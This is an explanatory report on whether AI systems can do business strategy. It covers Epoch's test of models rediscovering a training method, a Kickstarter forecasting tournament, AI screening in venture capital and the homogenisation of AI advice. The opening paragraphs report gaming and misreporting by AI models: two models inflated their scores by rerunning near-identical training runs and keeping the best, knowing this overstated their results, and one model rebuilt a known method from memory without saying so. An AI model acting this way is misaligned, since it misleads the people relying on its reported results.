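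Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although their records show they recognised that this would make the results look better than they were. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating runs raises the best score because scores vary by chance. If a useless method's scores typically vary by one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

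A model that cannot fully carry out a good idea would fail this test however inventive it was, so the failure doesn't show that the models lacked only ideas. Fable 5 did not match SDPO even when Epoch gave it the original paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still fell short. Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it.

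The comparison was also rather hard on them, because SDPO was one success from a field in which many teams try many ideas. A typical human team with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched it either. Epoch has so far tested only this one discovery. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

A smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), points to the same conclusion. It gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose original authors then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

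### Does verifiability explain the pattern?

Csaszar offers an explanation that would fit both the successes and the failures. A learning system improves only if it gets a clear signal of whether it succeeded, as a chess program does when it wins or loses. He calls strategy largely "nonverifiable" because it has no such signal, and argues that AI will be able to do strategy once scholars find ways to score it. Developers can use a reliable check to train the model, and the model can use it to discard bad ideas while it works.

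| Task | How anyone can tell whether a result is good | Can chance mislead them? |
|---|---|---|
| A move in Go | Play many games to the end | Hardly, over many games |
| The polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A computer checks each step of the proof | No |
| An attack on HAWK | Run it on a test key | No |
| A faster attack on weakened AES | Experts work through the argument, since the attack is too slow to run | No, but experts can make mistakes |
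| A new training method | Train a model and test it, several times | Yes |
| Closing a product line | Wait for years, without ever seeing the alternative | Yes |

AI's clearest successes are in the rows where answers can be checked exactly. The AES attack could not be checked that way. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

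Epoch's test had a score, which complicates the explanation. A measure of success is evidently not enough if each measurement is slow, computationally demanding and affected by luck. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A model with 3,000 hours of computing can do far fewer training runs, and a lucky one may mislead it or result in cheating. How verifiable a result is therefore depends on how often and how easily someone can repeat the check.

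But this can't be the whole explanation, because people found SDPO despite the same noise and expense. They may have had better judgment about which experiments to run, or more of them may have been trying.

### Why many business decisions are hard to check

Some business decisions are nearly as easy to check as a move in Go. If the appliance company wants a cheaper production schedule, software can confirm that a proposed one stays within every limit and costs less. A schedule that saves $200,000 is worth using even if no planner would have thought of it.

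Closing the toaster line is different because the company will do it only once, and a recession or a rival's new product may affect the results more than the decision does. Suppose an AI's advice raises the share of product launches that succeed from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need about 3,800 launches with the advice and 3,800 without it, which is more than any appliance company will ever make.

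Mari Sako of the University of Oxford, another contributor to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, calls such tasks "hard to learn" because no simple rule connects actions to results. Hullman similarly points out that past data may show what works for routine choices such as marketing campaigns, but that it isn't clear what a correct training example would look like for a large and innovative decision. People may also disagree about what counts as success, as the shareholders and the toaster workers would.

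Csaszar proposes several substitutes for a clear result. AI could forecast how share prices will react to strategic announcements or how well new products will sell, and experts could rate its plans against those of people. These measures would help with ordinary strategy, but some would discourage choices that experts don't expect. Share prices reflect what investors currently believe, and experts tend to mark down ideas they think won't work. In 1903, a system trained on either measure would have learned not to build aeroplanes. Lakhani's proposal avoids some of this problem by measuring outcomes objectively. He wants tournaments in which people, people with AI, and AI alone tackle the same strategic challenges, though the results would be only as realistic as the challenges.

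A lack of clear feedback does not by itself give people an advantage over AI. A chief executive might close only three product lines in her career, so she too has had little chance to learn. Her confidence in a bold plan may come from a good theory or from having been lucky once.

The Wright brothers' work suggests a way to combine Felin's view with Csaszar's. Their theory of flight was valuable partly because it showed them what to measure. They could then test wings in a wind tunnel cheaply, in minutes, and without risking a crash. AI can also get quick feedback on part of a problem when it can run the experiments itself, as Claude did when it tested its ideas about HAWK by computer.

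In a company, the experiment usually needs money and permission. Before it closes anything, the appliance company could buy in 500 coffee machines and sell them under its own name in one city to see whether anyone wants them. An AI could propose and design this trial. The trial would give the company some evidence about demand, but it could not show how rivals would respond to a full launch.

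## Can an AI recognise the unusual venture that will succeed?

Venture capital firms specialise in bets like the coffee machine launch. They use money from pension funds, universities and other backers to buy shares in young companies that often have few customers and no profits. Most of these companies return little, but a few return enough to make up for the rest. According to *Generative AI powered venture screening*, such firms usually finance less than 1% of the companies that apply to them.

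If Felin and Holweg are right that AI undervalues whatever is unlike the past, it should judge ordinary start-ups well but miss the unusual ones that become very large companies. Start-ups allow a partial check of this, because each one eventually raises more money, is sold, goes public or closes.

### Forecasting 30 crowdfunding campaigns

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that companies have yet to deliver. Csaszar thinks AI will be able to do strategy once someone finds a way to score strategic work, and the tournament scores one part of that work.

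The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in the autumn of 2025. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the results. An AI model turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the project's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. Evaluators read two summaries at a time and predicted which project would raise more. Comparing every project with every other, in both orders, takes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won, and put the predictions in a public archive before they knew the results.

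Each of 19 language models made all 870 comparisons. The 346 managers made three comparisons each and together covered the same 870, and their answers produced one combined ranking. Three investors, all students or recent graduates of a leading business school who had worked in finance or consulting, ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed.

The main score was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the true one. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column of the table shows the money that an evaluator's five favourites raised as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

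| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance because there were only 30 projects. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, while Anthropic's models of the time scored near the bottom of the AI group. The researchers then tested only the models on 26 more projects. Scores were a little lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest. All these models are now more than a year old.

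Csaszar and colleagues found that no pairing of a person with a model beat the better of the two. When they averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, for example, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which a human check on a stronger machine mostly adds mistakes. But they combined rankings that people and models had made separately. An investor who could question the model about a particular project might contribute something that averaging can't.

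The human judges were also a weaker comparison than they could have been. The managers earned $7.50 for reading six summaries, with a small chance of a bonus, and none of them met a founder. Good models beat these managers at judging short written summaries, but we don't know how the models would compare with a veteran investor who had spent a month with the company.

A forecaster could do much of the task by knowing a simple pattern. Kickstarter listed 17 of the 30 projects as apps, software or web services, and none of these raised more than $15,600. The eight projects that raised the most were all among the other 13. Someone who ranked those 13 above the 17, and tossed a coin for every pair within each group, would have ordered about 69% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor did. This rule is easy to state now that the results are known, but it suggests that a forecaster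 could score well here by knowing what buyers usually like, without being able to spot exceptions.

### Accurate probabilities are not enough

General forecasting contests have moved in the same direction. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the online contest, which is open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's December 2026 report *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025.

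If one applicant in 100 becomes a giant, a forecaster who gives every applicant a 1% chance will have the right probabilities on average, but won't help an investor choose between them. Questions in forecasting contests also specify the event to predict, whereas part of an investor's job is to imagine what an odd little company could become.

### How a good ranking can miss the best venture

Even a forecaster who can tell the applicants apart and is right about most of them can lose an investor a lot of money. Suppose ten ventures return between 0.1 and 50 times the money invested, and two selectors rank them in advance.

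| Return, as a multiple of the stake | True place | Selector A's place | Selector B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Selector A puts nine ventures in perfect order but places the best one last. Selector B spots the best one and gets the rest exactly backwards. For *n* ventures, the rank correlation is

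ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a venture's true place and its predicted place. For A, the squared differences add up to 90, which gives a correlation of +0.45. For B they add up to 240, which gives −0.45.

If each selector invests $1 million in each of its top three ventures, A gets back 3 + 2.5 + 2 = $7.5 million and B gets back 50 + 0.1 + 0.2 = $50.3 million. Choosing three ventures at random would return $18.3 million on average, far more than A, although seven times in ten it would miss the best venture and do no better than A. Yet A orders 36 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, or 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same in the tournament, so we can't conclude from its 79% alone that it had found the winners.

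Csaszar and colleagues checked this, and the results are in the last column of the tournament table. Two projects, a control device called the Prolo Ring and a modular vacuum cleaner called Fraction, raised 69% of all the money. An evaluator who left either of them out of the top five could have captured at most about two-thirds of the top-five money. Eleven models captured more than 83%, so they must all have picked both. The best investor captured 50%, and so must have missed at least one. The managers' combined ranking was a milder version of Selector B's, poor overall but right about these two projects.

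Good models can therefore find the big winners in a group, at least in this case. The choice of model matters a great deal, since the other eight captured less than half of the money. But this evidence rests on only two projects, a ring and a vacuum cleaner, and a crowd of ordinary managers picked both of them too. Products that appeal to thousands of buyers within weeks are very different from a company that most sensible people think is a bad idea.

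### Firms that automated their screening

Evidence on more unusual companies comes from *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023), which studied real investments by venture capital firms that began using machine learning to choose start-ups. These firms built platforms that tracked young companies and scored their prospects using patterns in the history of earlier ones. Firms don't reliably announce such tools, so Bonelli inferred adoption from job data, reasoning that a firm building its own platform needs data specialists.

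Bonelli then measured how familiar each start-up was by comparing its business description with those of start-ups in the same industry that had already received venture capital. A close match means somebody has tried a similar business before.

Firms that adopted the tools moved their money towards familiar start-ups and became better at choosing among them. More of their picks survived and raised another round of funding. But the firms also became less likely to back rare major successes, such as a start-up that floats on the stock market or produces a highly cited patent (Mazet Sonilhac, *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*).

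Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large the rare successes are. A hypothetical fund makes 20 equal investments. Before it buys the software, 12 fail completely, seven double their money and one returns 50 times its stake, for a total return of 64 stakes. Afterwards, six fail completely and 14 double their money, which halves the failures but cuts the total return by more than half, to 28 stakes.

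Firms that adopt data tools may already differ from other firms, so simply comparing the two groups would not show that the tools changed their choices. HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, an interview with Bonelli, explains how the study deals with this. When Amazon began renting out computing power through Amazon Web Services, starting a software or web company became much cheaper. Investors in those industries then had far more start-ups to sift through, which gave them a reason to automate. That reason came from Amazon's decision, not from a change in the investors' taste for risk.

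The argument holds only if cheap computing affected investors' choices mainly by leading them to automate, and it may have affected them in other ways. Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in 2018 that investors in the affected industries responded to the lower costs by making small first investments in many more young companies. Portfolios could also have become more familiar without any algorithm, because many similar web businesses were now cheap to start. Bonelli rightly says only that the evidence suggests the effects are causal.

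Data tools can also make investors more adventurous about whom they fund. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* reports that these tools make venture capital firms less reliant on closed networks and widen the range of founders who get seen and funded. When a firm that used them made its first investment in a region with little previous venture capital, later activity there rose by roughly 10 to 30%. This is compatible with Bonelli's finding. A start-up may be unusual because nobody in the investor's circle knows the founder, or because nobody has tried the business before. Software that searches company registers and websites can help investors find founders they don't know, but a score based on past companies makes it harder for an untried business to get funded.

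Bonelli's study dates from November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, so the tools it covers predate today's language models. Those tools were trained almost entirely on records of past start-ups. Current models are also trained on text about technologies, customers and the reasons earlier companies failed, and they can generate arguments for a business unlike any of those companies. The best models in the Kickstarter tournament did well without special training on past campaigns. Bonelli's result may therefore not apply to current models.

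One cause of the problem remains, though. A firm needs results to learn from if it is to improve its software. It will know within a year or two whether a start-up has raised more money, but major successes are rare and may take ten years to appear. Any tool that a firm tunes on fundraising results will tend to favour companies that soon raise more money, however capable the underlying model is.

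### When expert judges disagree

In its early days, Airbnb proposed that travellers sleep on air mattresses in strangers' living rooms. The investor Fred Wilson turned the company down, but Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator, was enthusiastic, as were junior members of Wilson's team. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) uses this story to introduce the idea that disagreement among competent people may be a sign that an unusual venture will succeed.

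Gius analysed 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges, many of them founders or investors, had scored 2,650 start-ups from 1 to 7. At least three judges had scored each start-up separately. Gius measured their disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores, which is a measure of spread. Five scores of 4 have a standard deviation of 0, while scores of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 have the same average but a standard deviation of about 2.5.

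Differences between judges scoring the same start-up accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between start-ups accounted for the other 38%. The judges disagreed least about the quality of the team and most about the business model.

Among start-ups with the same average score, those that the judges disagreed about more did better later. Disagreement 20% above the average was associated with about a third more funding, a 2.5% higher likelihood of at least $1 million in yearly revenue and, according to forecasts by the data company PitchBook, a 2% higher chance of being sold or going public.

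Gius attributes this to competition. If everyone can see that an idea is good, rivals will copy it, so a start-up that keeps its profits probably has an idea that some capable people reject. That is close to saying that the idea must surprise somebody. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Gius measured how much each start-up's description differed from all the others, and in the less distinctive half, disagreement did not predict revenue or a successful exit. Disagreement about an ordinary idea may mean only that one of the judges wasn't paying attention. Disagreement in this half was still associated with more funding, possibly because many early-stage investment firms let one enthusiastic partner back a company that the others dislike.

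Letting a single partner approve an investment can make a large difference. Suppose a firm has five partners, and each has an independent 30% chance of loving a certain odd but excellent start-up. A majority will support it only 16% of the time, but at least one partner will support it 83% of the time. The same rule also lets more bad companies through. If each partner has a 10% chance of loving a hopeless start-up, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time.

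A few things weaken the evidence. About half of the sample comes from a single competition in Arizona. Gius could match only 1,060 of the start-ups to one database of outcomes and 742 to another. He found that the divisive start-ups were no more likely to fail, which would rule out the explanation that they were just riskier. But companies that close quietly are probably the hardest to trace, so the data may miss some failures. The measure also misses any idea so strange that every judge rejects it.

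AI can use disagreement among judges too, because software can calculate the standard deviation of their scores as easily as the average. But it needs scores from judges who think differently. A tool that learns to predict the judges' average score loses the information in their disagreement, and asking the same model five times is a poor substitute for asking five people. In the Kickstarter tournament, rankings from most of the GPT-5 models correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, while the three investors agreed with one another only modestly. Some of the investors' disagreement was surely error, since one of them barely beat guessing.

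### Who makes the final decision

In nearly all venture capital firms, people still judge which unusual ventures will succeed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 people between May and December 2025 at firms that make substantial use of AI, mostly in Europe and North America. AI searched for companies, summarised documents, drafted memos and sometimes played devil's advocate before a meeting. The partners on the investment committee then decided whether to invest. General Atlantic's Ada likewise advises the firm's committee but has no vote.

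The reasons had more to do with accountability than accuracy. Pension funds and other backers entrust their money to particular partners and expect them to explain and answer for their choices. Some regulated funds must document that a person approved each investment. Several firms had tried letting an AI cast an indicative vote, but found that the systems agreed too readily or were too fragile to count as an independent opinion.

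Many investors also believe that a person can have conviction and an AI can't. Hellmann and colleagues agree, and define conviction as a strong belief without much data behind it, together with a willingness to bear the consequences. They say an AI can produce any number of contrarian arguments but can't stand behind one of them. They add that an AI can't have gut feelings because it isn't sentient.

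The part about consequences is right, for the reasons that make it hard to hold an AI accountable for anything. But being willing to lose money on a belief doesn't make the belief more accurate. Hellmann and colleagues themselves describe the future giants as essentially indistinguishable at the start from plainly bad ventures. If so, investors can't use conviction to tell them apart either. Similarly, the point about gut feelings shows that AI lacks a certain experience, but not that investors who have it choose better. The best argument for human judgment is that partners meet the founders and learn things about their honesty and persistence that no summary contains.

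Two firms in the study had gone further. At one, the committee consists of two partners and an AI model, and the partners discuss only companies that the model has rated favourably. The other, the most automated firm, has no committee and invests automatically when several models agree. Even so, it depends on other people having chosen first. It never leads a funding round but joins rounds on terms set in advance, and it judges founders partly by the track record of their earlier backers.

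Investors make the final decision, but only about start-ups that the software has already selected. One firm's software sorts through about 1,000 start-ups a week and forwards a few dozen. Another firm estimates that its partners look directly at only the top 5–7% of teams. A partner with a talent for spotting the next Airbnb can't use it on a company that the software ranked 400th, and the firm may never learn what it missed.

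Some of the firms know this and set their filters loosely, which lets through more weak companies along with the unusual ones. Reviewing them takes up partners' time, which the software was supposed to save. Meanwhile, some founders have begun rewriting their websites and profiles to match what they think the software favours. Mazet Sonilhac raises the possibility that founders will also start companies that resemble past successes, because those get funded.

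## Do organisations that use the same AI become easier to predict?

Investors who screen start-ups with similar software are likely to end up looking at similar companies, and other strategic decisions could converge in a similar way. Suppose the appliance company asks a popular language model whether to close its toaster line, and four competitors ask the same model about theirs. If it gives all five the same answer, each can make a good guess at what the others will do. Researchers call it homogenisation when the choices of people or firms become more alike.

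### How separate choices become alike

The five firms' answers would all come from one model with one set of leanings, although the text would not be identical because language models pick their words partly at random. Using different suppliers' models would help less than it might seem. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models probably learn from overlapping collections of web pages, such as those derived from the public archive Common Crawl, and that developers train them in similar ways. Firms in the same industry also tend to ask similar questions because they watch the same market.

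*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in the same special issue as *Can AI Do Strategy?*, argues that a model tends to favour the ideas that appear most often in its training text on the subject of a prompt. The model is then more likely to give common advice than rare advice, even where the rare advice would suit a firm better. A model that can solve a famous mathematical problem may still give a conventional answer to an ordinary business question.

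Shared advice can make firms fail together even when it improves each firm's odds. Suppose each of the five firms, working alone, would launch a different new product with a 40% chance of success. The AI instead advises all of them to launch coffee machines, which have a 50% chance of success that depends only on whether customers want another brand. The chance that all five fail rises from about 8% (0.6⁵) to 50%, because they now succeed or fail together. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that earlier research found such correlated errors where many decision-makers relied on one system, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture.

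An early example comes from a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, described in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). Writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced stories that were more alike than those of people working alone, though readers judged them more creative and better written.

### The same advice for different firms

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested strategic advice directly. They had seven models, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, choose between two options in each of seven strategic tensions:

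- exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones
- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- offering something different or competing on cost
- replacing workers with technology or using it to help them

The researchers call advice "trendslop" when it follows management fashion instead of the firm's situation. Each model answered 50 times, and nearly all of them favoured differentiation over low cost, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. They differed only on whether to explore new options or exploit existing ones, where ChatGPT heavily favoured exploring. A company that asked ChatGPT whether to keep a profitable toaster line or try something new might be told to try something new for reasons that have little to do with its own business.

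The researchers then tried to shift ChatGPT's answers. In more than 15,000 trials they reworded the question, asked for pros and cons, told the model it was the manager, or promised it a reward. On two of the tensions, cost and the use of technology, the favoured answers fell by less than 2% whatever they tried. On the other five, the answers moved by 22% on average, in either direction. Much of that came from swapping the order of the two options, which alone cut the favoured answers by 19%. In another 15,000 trials they varied the type of company, from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm, and how much detail they gave about it, which moved the answers by only 11% on average. When the model did not have to choose, it often recommended doing both.

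Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral result, which is questionable. If long-term investment suits nine firms in ten, an adviser that recommends it nine times in ten is doing well. The article does not score the quality of the advice or give figures for human consultants, who also follow fashions. Fortune (2026) suggests that AI may just present an old problem in a new medium. The more worrying result is that the company's circumstances made so little difference to the advice. Five firms that ask the same model get the same favourite ideas, whereas five consultants could each favour different ones. If a rival knows that a company follows a model that recommends being different 95 times in 100, the company's decision to be different carries only 0.07 bits of surprise.

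### Are different suppliers' models becoming more alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended requests. Software turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where identical answers score 1.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same question always resemble each other. One request was for a metaphor involving time. Answers that compare time to a river and to a thief express different ideas, but both are short, literary and about time. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-question pairs in one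 of the original tests. Some convergence remains after this correction, but less than the raw scores suggest.

The original study also had no human answers for comparison. In a new sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% involved a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers online, then left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

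Trends over time are less open to this objection, because the questions stay the same. Patel and colleagues tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance (1 minus the similarity) between models from different suppliers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 more varied requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They have not yet checked whether changes in answer length explain part of the decline. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar decline among 32 models.

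The newest study shows that the trend depends on what researchers measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied 25 measures to 18 models in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Fifteen of the models came from five families that each had a release in every year from 2024 to 2026.

| Feature of the answers | Change in the distance between families' models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
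| Overall meaning, by embedding | −10.0% |
| Information, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The sentence-by-sentence measure also agreed better with people's ratings of shared meaning, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42 for the embedding. Over the same period, each model's answers became more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Most of the models were small or cheap, so the largest may behave differently.

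A rival trying to predict a company needs the gist of the AI's recommendation, not details such as closing phrases. Different models seem to be converging on the gist even as their details diverge. Each model is also becoming more consistent in its own answers, which may matter more, because a rival who knows which model the company uses can ask it the same question and expect much the same answer.

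### Does the sameness reach people's finished work?

People can change or ignore what a model gives them. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same problem. Many of these programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% by May 2026. Variable names and routine code also became more alike, but Burtch found no such trend in the methods people used to solve the problems.

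His explanation is that programmers choose the method themselves and leave the rest to AI. Choices stay varied when people make them themselves but converge when they leave them to AI. A chief executive who has AI write up her decision to close the toaster line may sound like every other chief executive, but the decision is still hers. If she asks it what to do about falling margins, she hands over the decision that rivals would like to predict. Kaggle also rewards people for beating everyone else, which gives them a reason to look for different methods.

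Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested the effect of such rewards. They asked 400 people to write a short sales pitch for a digital camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Some could win a bonus for originality and others for quality. Among those with AI, people rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches and copied less of the AI's text. Their pitches were of modestly lower quality, and still varied less than those of people who had no AI. People more familiar with AI tended to rely on it more and produced more similar writing. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) argues more generally that users of the same tool who compete for attention and market share have a reason to move away from what it gives everyone. The experiment suggests that rewarding originality does make AI-assisted writing more varied, but that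 an online bonus is too small a reward to make it as varied as writing done without AI.

Scientists compete to produce original work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. More successful scientists may take up AI sooner, which could explain the gap, but it remained among scientists with similar early careers. To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped papers by subject and calculated how much of the map random batches covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that used AI also led to 22% less follow-on engagement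 between scientists.

Most of the AI in these papers was older software for finding patterns in data, so language models' tendency to produce common phrases can't explain the narrowing. The most likely cause is that AI drew scientists to topics with plenty of data. It could similarly draw firms to markets with good sales data, which their rivals can usually buy too. But individual papers may still be original even as the group covers fewer topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to combine knowledge in more novel ways.

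### What predictability costs

Matching pennies, a simple game, puts a price on being predictable. A company and its rival each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the rival wins 1 from the company, and if they differ, the company wins 1 from the rival. If the rival guesses a share *p* of the company's moves correctly, its average gain per round is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

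A rival who guesses 60% of the moves therefore gains 0.2 a round, or 20 over 100 rounds. One who guesses 50% gains nothing.

The company can stop the loss by tossing a coin and playing whatever comes up. No rival can then expect to guess more than half of its moves, however good the rival's AI is. Choosing at random has no downside here, because heads and tails are worth the same. This also works for some business choices, such as when a retailer has two equally good weeks for a surprise sale.

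But strategic options are rarely worth the same. Suppose the appliance company has ten possible moves, one that would earn $3 million and nine that would each lose $1 million. If it picks by rolling a ten-sided die, its move carries 3.3 bits of surprise for its rivals, but it loses $600,000 on average. If it instead makes the good move that every model recommends, and its rivals' preparations cost it a third of the gain, it still earns $2 million. A shared AI may make good, obvious moves easy to find, but moves that are both good and unexpected remain scarce.

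### Can a tool that everyone has give anyone an advantage?

In 1991 the strategy scholar Jay Barney defined competitive advantage in similar terms, as following a value-creating strategy that no current or potential competitor is following at the same time. Barney and his colleagues have since argued that AI can't be a lasting source of advantage because it will be widely available. On this view, AI becomes a cost of doing business that only lets a firm keep up with its competitors.

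In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar replies that internet access was also becoming widespread in 1995, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages on it because they understood sooner what it made possible. He expects the same of firms that redesign their decision processes around AI and give it data nobody else has. Lakhani likewise thinks the advantage comes from the skill and speed an organisation develops by using the tool.

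These replies are consistent with much of Barney's argument, because in each of them the advantage comes from something the firm has and its rivals lack, such as data, foresight or skill, which AI makes more valuable. The comparison with 1995 also focuses on the winners, although a great many firms had the internet and very few became as successful as Amazon.

The remaining disagreement is about whether differences between firms survive when they all consult the same model. The trendslop study suggests that describing the company does not change the advice much, but it described companies only by type. A private fact, such as a supplier's coming price rise, might change the answer considerably, and rivals who don't know that fact would not get the same answer. Firms can also frame their questions differently. Romasanta and colleagues recommend asking a model for the strongest possible case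 for an unfashionable strategy, such as competing on cost. A rival who asks only the obvious question may never see that case.

### What actual firms have done

The evidence from real companies is limited and mixed. The venture capital firms Bonelli studied moved towards familiar start-ups after they adopted data tools. In *Striking the Balance*, Weck, Ademi and colleagues (2026) studied large American companies in the S&P 500 from 2014 to 2022. Companies with a moderate focus on AI had more distinctive strategies than those with little focus on it, but companies with a heavy focus had more similar strategies. The data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they provide almost no evidence about advice from language models.

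*Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior* describes a March 2026 study of Chinese firms by Yongxiang Wang, Zhanhong Wu and Jun Zhang. Firms that adopted generative AI imitated their peers' investments less, especially if they were privately owned or in high-tech industries. A firm that can analyse a market for itself has less need to watch what others do. Well-run firms may also be the ones that both adopt AI early and make up their own minds. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) found that after firms installed AI products, their patents became more original and a higher share built on the firm's own earlier technology. Each firm seems to have gone further in its own direction, which fits Csaszar's reply.

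Laboratory results also suggest less copying. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding among investors with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information than people did and followed the crowd less. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow the crowd when that was the best choice.

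Companies that copy each other less may still make similar decisions. A company may stop watching its rivals and consult a model instead, then make the same decision as they do because they consulted the same model. These studies of firms measured investments, patents and how distinctive strategies were, but not whether competitors could predict what a firm would do next.

A company can run a rough version of that test itself by giving several leading models only the information an outsider could have and asking each one many times what the company will do next. If 70% of the answers are that the company will close the toaster line and make coffee machines, the plan has only about half a bit of surprise for a rival who runs the same test and trusts the result. The plan may still be the best one, but the board should assume that competitors will be ready for it.

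## What happens when every firm leaves its strategy to AI?

Suppose the appliance company and its competitors stop asking AI for advice and let it choose their strategies. Each firm has its own system, which learns only from that firm's results, so the firms no longer share an adviser. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) uses a mathematical model of such a market to examine whether the AI systems would compete away everyone's profits, keep finding better strategies, or settle into a routine. In the model, they settle into a routine. Each system learns to predict the results of its own choices almost perfectly, but it may never try a better option that was on its list from the start.

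### What the AI knows and how it chooses

Neshenko and Ryall call everything that a deployed AI system can represent and act on its "awareness frame". The frame consists of a list of business models the firm could adopt, a list of results the system can record (such as profit or market share), and a set of forecasting rules that connect the two. The lists may have trillions of entries, but they are finite.

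In each period the AI forecasts what every business model on its list would earn over a fixed number of periods, *T*, and picks the one with the highest total, counting later profits for less than earlier ones. The firm carries out the choice, and the AI uses the result to shift weight towards the forecasting rules that predicted it well. If two rules start with equal weight, and one gave what happened a 90% chance while the other gave it 30%, their weights become 75% and 25%.

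The AI gets results only for the business model the firm used. If the appliance company keeps making toasters, its AI gets more data about toasters but none about coffee machines.

### Two firms and three plans

Neshenko and Ryall's main example has two firms that sell the same product. To make their numbers concrete, let the product be a coffee machine, with output in thousands of machines a month and profit in thousands of dollars a month. Each machine costs $10 to make, and the price in dollars is

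price = 100 − total output.

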